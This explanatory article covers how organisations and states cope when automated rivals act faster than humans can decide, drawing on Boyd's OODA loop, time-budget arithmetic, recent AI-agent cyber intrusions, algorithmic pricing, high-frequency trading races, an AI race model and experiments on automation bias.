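# How organisations and states can respond when automated rivals act faster than they can decide

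## What is a decision loop, and what happens when it tightens?

A decision loop is the repeated sequence in which an actor observes a situation, interprets it, decides, acts, and observes the result. A loop takes a goalkeeper less than a second but may take a ministry a month. Loops matter most where two sides act on each other, because each side's move changes the situation the other has just observed.

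Automation shortens some loops much more than others. A program attacking a computer network can try something, read the result and try something else within seconds. The network's defenders still have to notice an alert, work out what it means and find somebody with the authority to switch off a server. Officers watching for missiles and exchanges watching for a market crash face a similar problem, because the other side's move may take effect before anyone has decided how to respond.

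### Boyd's loop

The best-known account of the loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown the F-86 fighter in the Korean War. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces it to the 1970s and to Boyd's earlier work on dogfighting. Boyd named four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). In a series of briefings over the next two decades, he extended the idea from air combat to war in general. Raska credits him with some influence on the US Army's field manual of 1982 and the Marine Corps' warfighting manual of 1989.

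Observing means taking in raw information, such as the sight of another aircraft banking left. Orienting means making sense of that information. The pilot recognises, from training and experience, that the other aircraft is starting a turn that will put it on his tail. He then decides on one of the responses he can think of and acts by rolling his own aircraft, which gives him something new to observe. Boyd considered orientation the most important step and called it the "genetic code" of decision-making. It governs what the pilot looks for and which options occur to him, so a pilot who misreads the turn will make the wrong move however quickly he decides.

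To "get inside" an opponent's loop is to act again before he has finished responding to the last move. Suppose one pilot needs four seconds for a full loop and the other needs ten. By the time the slower pilot responds to the first move, the faster one has moved twice more, and the response fits a position that no longer exists. The slower pilot's next observation then mixes the effects of his own late action with moves he has not yet understood. Boyd came to think that the main aim was to cause this confusion, and that speed was only one way to do it. The next section considers whether the faster side does in fact win.

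A case from 2026 follows the same pattern, with a machine on one side. *Старые системы киберзащиты не успевают за атаками* (2026), a survey of attack data by the Russian technology site iXBT, relays the case from CrowdStrike, an American security company. An AI agent was attacking medical organisations in Argentina. After a defence blocked its first attempt to get in, the agent changed tactics within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes after that, it had five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse) from the server that manages the network's accounts. CrowdStrike estimates that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a few dozen for a person.

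*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) points out that a slow decision can miss the period in which it would have worked, and that a decision based on a single snapshot may be out of date by the time anyone carries it out. The paper is about the contest over what people believe, but the point applies more widely. Checking the situation again before acting solves the problem of the outdated snapshot, but it takes time.

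Machines also speed up the four steps unevenly. Raska's commentary for the Singapore school RSIS, *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), describes Ukrainian forces using software that reviews drone footage in seconds, where an operator might need hours. This speeds up observing and the simplest part of orienting, but the rest of orienting is harder to automate. Raska cites the strategist James Johnson's warning that automating the loop may marginalise orientation. Software trained on past data can quickly misinterpret a new situation.

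### People in, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much a person still has to do once a machine carries part of the loop.

With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. A banking app works this way when it holds a transfer until the customer confirms it. So does an armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, whose crew must release each missile.

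With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Adaptive cruise control works this way. So does a Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode, which fires at incoming missiles unless its operators intervene.

When a human is *out of* the loop, someone switches the system on and has no further part in what it does. Airbags and naval mines work this way. RSIS's commentary forecasts more such systems within two decades, including ones that intercept hypersonic missiles under preset rules without human oversight.

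These phrases describe what a person is allowed to do, which matters little if they have no time to do it. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second. Someone with a button to veto it would be on the loop by definition, but effectively out of it, because they could not press the button in time.

### The time budget

How much time a person has can be put as a subtraction:

*time budget = time until harm − detection time − execution time*

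Time until harm runs from the rival's move to its damaging effect. Detection time runs from the move to when a warning reaches someone who can decide. Execution time runs from the order to when it takes effect. In Boyd's terms, detection is observing and execution is acting, so the budget is the time left for orienting and deciding. If the budget is negative, no decision made after the warning can prevent the harm.

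A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The country under attack may want to launch its own missiles before the warheads hit their silos. If satellites, radars and the officers who check them need 10 minutes to get a credible warning to the head of state, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes another 5, the head of state has 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 minutes to decide. (The 10 and 5 are round numbers chosen for illustration.) If a submarine close to the coast fires instead, with a flight time of 12 minutes, the result is 12 − 10 − 5 = −3 minutes, which leaves no time to decide.

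Waiting for a second type of sensor helps to rule out a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not happening, but each minute of waiting uses up one of the fifteen available. The time pressure also depends on the choice of what counts as harm. A country whose forces can survive the strike and still retaliate has much less reason to act before the warheads land.

Physics sets the 30 minutes, and no software shortens the flight of a ballistic missile. Nothing comparable protects a computer network.

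### How fast intrusions have become

Most of the measurements come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they measure. CrowdStrike (2026) publishes the most quoted figure, the average "breakout time" of criminal intrusions, which is the time between an attacker first getting into a network and moving from that machine to another. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* (2026) reports a measure of data theft from Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which reviewed more than 750 incidents. The annual *Digital Defense Report* from Microsoft (2026), which also sells security products, covers July 2025 to June 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) gives its main numbers.

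| What the clock measures | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry to a second machine, average, criminal intrusions | 29 minutes (2025) | 1 hour 58 minutes (2018) | CrowdStrike, security vendor |
| First entry to theft of data | 72 minutes (2025) | 285 minutes (a year before) | Unit 42, security vendor, in BusinessWorld |
| Discovery of a software flaw in the wild to a working attack, median | well below 24 hours (2025–26) | none given | Microsoft, software and security vendor, in Help Net Security |
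| One criminal group's hand-over of access to another, median | 22 seconds (2025) | over 8 hours (2022) | unnamed, in iXBT |
| Full repair of a flaw already under attack, median | 43 days (2026) | 32 days (a year before) | Verizon, telecoms company, in iXBT |

The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, and SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry. Defenders may meet attacks this fast, but these cases are not typical. The 72-minute figure may not be typical either. BusinessWorld gives it as a general figure, whereas iXBT says it describes only the fastest cases that Unit 42 investigated.

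These numbers also need careful handling because a vendor sees only its own customers and the victims who call it in, and it benefits when buyers feel hurried. AI should not get credit for the whole trend, either. CrowdStrike says breakout was 65% faster in 2025 than in 2024, which implies a breakout time of about 48 minutes in 2024. That means about 70 of the 89 minutes cut from breakout time since 2018 were cut before 2025. The first documented ransomware extortion that ran automatically came only in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's account of Microsoft's findings. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, now says that breakout time no longer reflects reality because the gap between human and machine speed has almost closed, and the company is discussing a replacement measure.

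Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that AI has cut the time attackers need, once inside a network, to find credentials, move between machines and take data out "from days to minutes". But Microsoft says that in most of the campaigns it observes, people still choose the targets, make the operational decisions and carry out the most complex intrusions by hand. It expects this reliance on people to fade soon. For now, attackers have a slow decision loop as well as a fast one, because many of the steps that run at machine speed come between human decisions.

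The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a government body with no product to sell, so its agreement that AI is speeding up attacks carries some weight. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judges AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without much changing their goals. The review's headline figures measure the number of incidents, not their speed. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) lists 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a trade association's summary, adds that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks created a new class of attack. On this evidence, AI has mostly made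 familiar attacks quicker and cheaper.

### An intrusion, worked through

An older rule of thumb, "1-10-60", asks defenders to detect an intruder within 1 minute, investigate within 10 and remove the intruder within 60. If breakout is the harm and the 60 minutes are execution time, the time left to investigate and decide in 2018 was 118 − 1 − 60 = 57 minutes, ample for a ten-minute investigation and a decision. With the 2025 average breakout time of 29 minutes, it is 29 − 1 − 60 = −32 minutes, so a team that meets the rule would be 32 minutes late even if it investigated and decided instantly.

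The result is sensitive to the inputs. If software can isolate a machine within a minute of the order, the budget becomes 29 − 1 − 1 = 27 minutes, which is enough for a person to make the decision. Faster isolation does not help against the 27-second breakout, because the attacker has moved on before the one-minute alarm. The definition of harm matters as much. Breakout does no harm by itself, but after it defenders must clean several machines instead of one. If the harm is stolen data, and theft comes after 72 minutes, even the sixty-minute removal leaves a budget of 11 minutes.

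Real teams do worse than the rule. iXBT describes an attack in September 2026 on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, an organisation that looks for software flaws. The attackers got into its ticketing system through two previously unknown flaws and used AI agents to carry out the rest of the attack. The institute took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and another 9 hours to contain the attack. Given the average breakout time of 29 minutes, its budget was 29 minutes − 19 minutes − 9 hours, or almost nine hours below zero. The institute spent most of the 28 hours between detection and first response, when a team has to orient and decide, and better alarms would have saved at most 19 minutes.

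Software repair has the same problem over a longer timescale. According to Microsoft, attackers typically have a working attack within a day of a flaw's discovery in the wild. Organisations take a median of 43 days to fully repair a flaw that is already under attack. The two periods start at different moments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. In June 2026 the American cyber security agency CISA cut federal bodies' deadline for repairing the most dangerous flaws to three days.

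### Six responses

An organisation or state that has too little time to decide before harm occurs can speed up its own process, avoid having to decide in that time, or delay or prevent the harm. These three approaches give six possible responses.

1. Decide faster: give people better warnings, clearer authority and more practice, so that their judgement fits into the minutes they have.
2. Decide earlier: authorise an action before the event, for a subordinate or a machine to take when stated conditions are met, which is called pre-delegation.
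3. Let a machine decide: use defensive automation, systems that detect and counter an attack without waiting for a person's approval.
4. Need less time: build resilience, the ability to absorb a first blow, keep working and recover, so that the answer no longer has to come before the harm.
5. Discourage the attack: make it likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or threaten costs afterwards (deterrence by punishment), so that the clock seldom starts.
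6. Agree to slow down: settle with rivals on limits that lengthen the time until harm, much as a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading for a set time when prices fall too far.

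## When does being slower than a rival do real harm?

Each of the six responses costs money or reduces control, so it makes sense to check first whether being slower does harm. Slowness causes defeat in some contests but not all, although Boyd's picture of a pilot who keeps responding to moves his opponent has already finished suggests that it always does. In other contests the slower side loses little, or loses for reasons unrelated to how fast it decides. In at least one market, the slower firms may earn more than they would if every firm moved at the same pace.

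### Shops that change their prices once a week

Online retail is a good place to start because anyone can record how often a shop changes its prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers, including Amazon and Walmart, from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour. One updated its prices daily, in the early morning, and two updated theirs weekly, just after midnight on Sunday.

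The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones' price changes. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and the second fastest 34% more often. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

An example with invented numbers shows why a slow shop might choose a high price. Two shops sell the same medicine and have no costs. At equal prices, each sells 20 packs a day. For every dollar of difference between their prices, the cheaper shop sells one more pack a day and the more expensive shop sells one fewer. If both set their prices at the same moment, both end up charging $20 and taking $400 a day, because neither can do better by changing its price alone.

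Now suppose that one shop can change its price at any time while the other has to keep the same price all week. The fast shop's most profitable reply to any price is halfway between that price and $20. The slow shop knows that if it cuts its price, the fast shop will follow it down, so it will win few customers. If it raises its price, the fast shop will follow it part of the way up, so it will lose fewer customers than it otherwise would. The slow shop's best choice is $30, and the fast shop replies with $25. The slow shop then sells 15 packs for $450 and the fast one sells 25 packs for $625. Both take more than $400, though the fast shop gains more, and the extra money comes from their customers.

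In Brown and MacKay's model, the slow firm chooses its price to maximise a weighted average:

*(1 − α) × profit before the rival reacts + α × profit after the rival reacts*

Here α is the share of the slow firm's pricing period that is left once the rival can react. If the firms move together, α is 0 and the price is $20. If the rival reacts instantly, α is 1 and the price is $30. If one shop reprices weekly and its rival reprices daily, the rival can react after one day, with six of the seven days left, so α is 6/7. The weekly shop then charges $28 and the daily shop charges $24.

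The effect in the real market is smaller. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the allergy data and estimated that the differences in speed raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduce the benefit consumers get from buying by 4%. In the model, a firm does better when it is faster or slower than its rival than when their speeds match, so staying slow may be a sensible choice for a shop.

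The data cover a single product category, and the weekly retailers may charge more for other reasons, such as having customers who care less about price. The paper finds that delivery costs mostly do not explain the gap, but says that differences in demand could contribute.

Buyers can be harmed even when both sellers have fast software. Brown and MacKay show that two programs reacting to each other's prices can settle on prices as high as a cartel's, without any agreement between the firms. Prices can also fail to settle. On Amazon, one seller's program set a book's price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised the price by about 27%, until the book was listed at nearly $24 million.

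### Races that last a few microseconds

Small delays matter much more in share trading. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell shares at £10.00, and news arrives that makes them worth £10.01. Until the firm cancels its offer, anyone can buy a share for a penny less than it is worth. Several rivals' computers send orders to buy, the firm's computer sends a cancellation, and the exchange handles the messages in the order they arrive. Only the sender of the first message benefits. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

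Ordinary market records don't show these races because they leave out the orders that arrived too late. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, compares this to seeing the winner of a race but not the losers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses message data from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel.

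Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. That is about 500 races a day per share, or some 50,000 across the index. Races most often last 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they make up about a fifth of all trading volume. The same six firms account for more than 80% of both wins and losses.

The average race is worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move), but there are a great many races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together they act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Firms that offer to buy and sell know that they will sometimes lose a race, so they quote slightly worse prices to everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market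 design without these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

Slowness therefore does two kinds of harm here. A racing firm that falls 10 microseconds behind loses almost every race, and better human decision-making could not help it, because a blink lasts at least ten thousand times as long as a race. A pension fund that never enters a race still pays the 0.5 basis points, but faster computers would be an expensive way to avoid so small a charge. The fund would gain more from a change in the exchange's rules, such as batch auctions, which remove the advantage of arriving first.

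### Attacks that were always automatic

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that machine-speed attacks are decades old and can be stopped without AI, though security companies often claim otherwise. He points out that the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988. In 2003, the number of machines infected by another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers without anyone directing it.

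By that standard, generative AI is slow. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". He also thinks that publicity exaggerates how many criminals use AI, since most can buy a ready-made service that works better. His example is PromptLock, a university research project that vendors and the press called the first AI-powered ransomware, although nobody had used it in a real attack.

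He recommends preventing attacks instead of racing them, and the history of the worms supports him. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind Slammer about six months before the outbreak, and the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before. No team could have reacted within 8.5 seconds, but teams had weeks to decide to install the patch, which would have made such a fast reaction unnecessary.

Defenders are now missing even that kind of deadline. Verizon's median time to fully repair a flaw already under attack rose from 32 days to 43 in 2026 (see the last section's table). *Старые системы киберзащиты не успевают за атаками* compares this with a study of how long attackers take to try out a newly published flaw, where the average fell from 115 days in 2024 to 44 days in 2025. Using the earlier figures, a typical organisation finished its repairs 83 days before the first attempt, but using the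 later ones it finished only one day before. These gaps combine medians with averages and figures from different years, so only the direction is reliable. Even so, 71 of the 82 days lost came from faster attackers and 11 from slower repairs, which suggests that Hutchins understates how much has changed.

His comparison with worms is also weak because a worm repeats one method very fast and fails wherever that method fails. The agent that attacked the Argentine medical organisations switched tactics within half a minute of being blocked, which no worm of 2003 could do. Use of such agents seems to be growing. According to iXBT, CrowdStrike has recorded three times as many intrusions involving AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, though CrowdStrike sells protection against them.

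### Which step was slow?

The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure on 21 September 2026 is a hard case for Hutchins because it began with two flaws that had no fix. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) relays the institute's account. The flaws were in Zammad, the institute's ticketing program. Together they let the attackers run their own code on the server and then take full control of it "in seconds". The attackers then read and copied data from other services.

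The institute could see the agent choosing each next step by itself, but called the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent guessed passwords while it was trying to intercept traffic, and the guessing disrupted the interception. It also commented its code so fully that investigators could easily reconstruct its work.

The slow step was the 19-hour wait for a first response, as the last section's figures showed. The institute's own response team, DIVD CSIRT, lists the case from 22 September, the day after the attack, which is consistent with that delay. The team's actions and the separation of the network into compartments still stopped the attackers from getting deeper, though by then "some of the damage was already done".

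Prevention might have worked even here. The attackers got in through a flaw that affects Zammad versions 6.3.0 to 6.5.4 but is not exploitable in versions 7.0.0 to 7.1.3. The institute was presumably running an older version, so a routine upgrade would have protected it before anyone knew about the flaw.

Other victims are slow to notice the attack. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports a case described by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency who was helping the victim. Attackers using more than 30 types of AI agent logged in with valid passwords, got past the second login check, stole data and encrypted the company's files, all in 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems began to fail. Nobody has independently verified the account. If it is right, a faster crisis team would have made no difference, because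 the company did not know about the attack until it was over.

The institute needed people with the authority and the plans to act at any hour, including at weekends, whereas Kennedy's client needed an alarm. A single figure for "response time" would not show this difference between the two victims. iXBT reports that specialists now recommend timing each stage of the defence separately.

### The pace of war

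One objection to the military case for speed is that armies spend most of their time on things other than deciding. Suppose a division needs 4 hours to plan a move and 72 hours to carry it out. Software that cuts the planning to 4 minutes shortens the whole operation by about 5%. Trucks still have to bring up fuel and ammunition, a cargo ship still takes more than a week to cross the Atlantic, and an ordinary cruise missile still needs over an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres.

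Boyd did not recommend haste either. In the Korean War, the Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb faster and fly higher than his own F-86. He attributed the F-86's success partly to its bubble canopy, which gave the pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch sooner from one manoeuvre to the next. Historians also credit the better training of American pilots. The canopy and controls helped a pilot see what was going on and change his mind, rather than act sooner on his first impression. A headquarters that has misread the enemy will have more mistakes to undo if it issues ten orders a day instead of two.

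The objection is right about campaigns, but it is weaker once the forces are in place and the target can move. Suppose that in an artillery duel an enemy gun fires and drives away four minutes later. Radar locates it in half a minute, and aiming and the shell's flight take another minute and a half. That leaves 4 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 2 minutes to decide. A battery that must wait ten minutes for permission from headquarters will hit an empty field every time, even if both sides have identical guns and plenty of shells.

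Automation need not lead to haste, because a commander doesn't have to use the time it saves to act sooner. In the last section's missile example, the head of state had 15 minutes. If better software cut detection time by three minutes, he could use them to check whether the warning was a false alarm. Automating the mechanical parts of the loop in this way protects time for orientation. It becomes dangerous when each side uses the time it saves to strike earlier, because that leaves the other side with less time.

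Speed can also make a rival more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of a state whose automated systems could find and destroy another country's nuclear weapons before that country could retaliate. In a crisis, the threatened country might launch its weapons while it still had them.

### When the laggard cuts corners

States can also be slow to develop a technology, on a timescale of years. The working paper by Stafford and colleagues uses a formal model to work out what a state does when it believes it is behind. In the model, two states race to be the first to use a risky technology, such as a new AI weapon.

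In each period, each state may gain a random amount of technical knowledge, so the state that is behind can catch up. Each then chooses whether to deploy or to wait until it understands the technology better. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands well. Using the powerful version improves a state's chance of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

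The answer depends on how far behind the slower side is and how much it fears the other side winning, which the paper calls enmity. A much simplified version with invented numbers illustrates this. A state values winning at 1, a rival's victory at −3 and a disaster at −10. Cutting corners brings a 10% chance of disaster. A state level with its rival has a 50% chance of winning if it waits and 60% if it cuts corners. For a state close behind, the chances are 10% and 45%, and for one far behind, 5% and 15%.

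| Position | Expected result of waiting | Expected result of cutting corners | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 | 0.6 − 0.9 − 1.0 = −1.3 | Wait |
| Close behind | 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6 | 0.45 − 1.35 − 1.0 = −1.9 | Cut corners |
| Far behind | 0.05 − 2.85 = −2.8 | 0.15 − 2.25 − 1.0 = −3.1 | Wait |

Only the state close behind gambles. The paper compares it to a runner near the end of a race who can still win, but only by cheating. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind have given up. If the loss from a rival's victory were only 0.5 instead of 3, the state close behind would also do better to wait (−0.35, against −0.78 for gambling). This is why the paper predicts that Britain would not sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might.

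In the full model, when enmity is high and the laggard is close, the risk of disaster falls if the laggard catches up, so a leader that works to keep a narrow lead may be making itself less safe. The leader also has a reason to deploy early, before the laggard does something reckless. Safety research that makes a powerful version somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states that would have held back now use it. Once safety passes a certain level, every further improvement reduces the risk.

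The model rests on assumptions about how states weigh these outcomes, and it has not been tested against data. Governments also have to guess where they stand in a race, so a state that is ahead can take the risks of one that is behind. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American programme, as the paper notes, but Germany was never close to having one and had surrendered two months before the Americans tested theirs in July 1945. The Americans went ahead with the test although some physicists still worried that it might set off a catastrophe.

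### How the damage grows with delay

The cases look less contradictory when compared by how much damage each extra minute of delay does. It does very little to the weekly retailers, because they lose only some sales to a rival's price cut before they can respond on Sunday. In a trading race, all the damage occurs within ten microseconds, and a firm that is a second late loses no more than one that is a microsecond late. In a network intrusion, the damage increases in steps as the attackers reach another machine, copy the data and then encrypt the files.

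Extra speed gains nothing if the response still falls between the same two steps. Suppose the Dutch institute's attackers had copied what they wanted within the first two hours. Halving the 19-hour wait for a first response would have saved none of that data, though it would have given the attackers less time to look for more. An organisation that pays to respond twice as fast may still respond after the damage is done, so it needs to know when the steps come before it decides how much to spend on speed.

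Being slower than a rival does real harm when the rival's move takes effect before the victim can respond and the victim cannot easily undo it. This is true of stolen data or a destroyed missile silo, but not of a lost sale or a badly set price. The victim must also have had a response that would have worked in time. A team that cannot disconnect an infected server gains nothing by deciding sooner to do so.

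Even when slowness does harm, faster decisions help only if deciding is the slow step, as it was for the battery waiting on its headquarters. They do not help a company that fails to notice the attack or a division that is waiting for fuel. Even where deciding is slow, earlier work such as a software upgrade may remove the need for a fast decision at a lower cost. And if the rival's lead is uncertain and the technology could harm both sides, a state can do itself more damage by hurrying to catch up than by remaining slow.

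## Can people keep the decision and still act in time?

An organisation can keep a person in charge of a fast contest in two ways. It can speed up the person's decisions so that approval comes in time, which keeps them "in the loop", or it can let a machine act and give the person a veto, which puts them "on the loop".

### Making people faster

A headquarters spends much of its time on a target gathering information. Someone has to match a satellite image to an intercepted radio signal, check the place against a list of hospitals and schools, and find an aircraft within range. AI decision support does much of this work and leaves the approval to a person.

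The US military's Maven Smart System uses image recognition and data from many sensors to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Citing Bloomberg, the paper adds that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

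A commander can use the time saved to think harder about each target or to hit more of them. Suppose 20 people each work a 12-hour shift, which gives them 14,400 minutes a day between them. With 100 targets a day, they have 144 minutes for each. With 1,000 targets they have about 14 minutes, which may be enough if software has already gathered the information. With 10,000 they have less than a minute and a half, and their approval means little. (These numbers are invented.)

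Mistakes at this stage can kill civilians. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. It is not publicly known whether AI advice played a part.

A rehearsed playbook saves time because people do most of the thinking beforehand. In January 2009, geese knocked out both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after it left New York, and the pilots had about three and a half minutes before landing in the Hudson River. Their checklist for losing both engines was written for an aircraft at cruising height, where they would have had far more time, and they completed only part of it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit immediately, although the checklist put that step much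 later. This kept the aircraft's electrical power on, and all 155 people on board survived. Training let the crew do the routine steps quickly, but they also had to recognise that the checklist didn't fit their situation.

Moving authority to a lower rank cuts out the wait for permission. The artillery battery in the last section had two minutes to decide and waited ten for headquarters. If the battery's own commander can approve the shot, the decision can be made in time. But headquarters may know about a friendly patrol near the target that the commander doesn't. Letting an engineer disconnect a server at night without first asking the director could likewise have shortened the Dutch institute's 19-hour wait, but the engineer might shut down a working service over a false alarm. Unlike pre-delegation, this approach still has a person judge the situation as it happens.

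### Do people check a machine's advice?

When software does the observing and much of the orienting, the person's main contribution is to notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, makes people less likely to notice. People can also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

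Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They began with five untimed practice rounds with feedback. In the next ten rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. After answering, they received a suggestion and could keep or change their answer.

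The suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. Participants read that this adviser either had received "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. These three variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants got no suggestion and could not change their answer.

Participants who got a suggestion changed their answer 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's background in AI, using an index that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their model, when the adviser was an AI, an estimated 20% of people with the least background switched, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 16% of those with the most. They attribute this to complete beginners distrusting AI, people who know a little trusting it too much, and people who know more being better at judging when to use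 it.

Participants with below-average general trust in AI paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been well tested, while those with above-average trust followed its advice more often when it had been. People who did well in the practice rounds relied on AI less. Those with a perfect practice score switched their answer after its advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

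The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had good reason to accept help. The top end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

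In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz, now working with Samotin, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer by looking carefully. Out of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those where its advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the young civilians in 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

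The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain this, but they can't show it, because the civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and the cadets three years later. The cadets were also students doing a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus, which is very different from deciding whom to shoot.

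Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or roughly 524 rounds in total. The analysis covers nearly that many, 516, so it seems to include many rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and needed no change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

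Algorithm aversion can still kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of time pressure, because the shorter time limit came with a more obscured picture. Research outside the military tests this more directly. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues found that people stuck less closely to an AI's answer when they had more time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on AI used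 the help differently from those who didn't. A display that works well without time pressure may therefore work badly in a crisis.

More reliable software does not solve the problem either, because few people keep looking for mistakes in a system that has long been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

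### The Patriot crew's minute

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base. Both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

The battery's radar had picked up an object descending fast towards it. The Patriot software compared the object's speed and path with stored patterns and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The patterns were broad because they covered such missiles from anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery then sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but got no valid reply. The Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of challenge that might have worked.

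The crew saw the aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, labelled as a missile and heading for them. It had not answered the challenge. The communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace was still on its way from the United States. They could have held their fire, but all the evidence they had came from the system they were supposed to check.

A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the original classification had been right. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on false alarms.

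The veto failed because the crew had no independent evidence and thought doing nothing was more dangerous. An extra minute would have helped, but only because it would have brought new information beyond the label they were already looking at.

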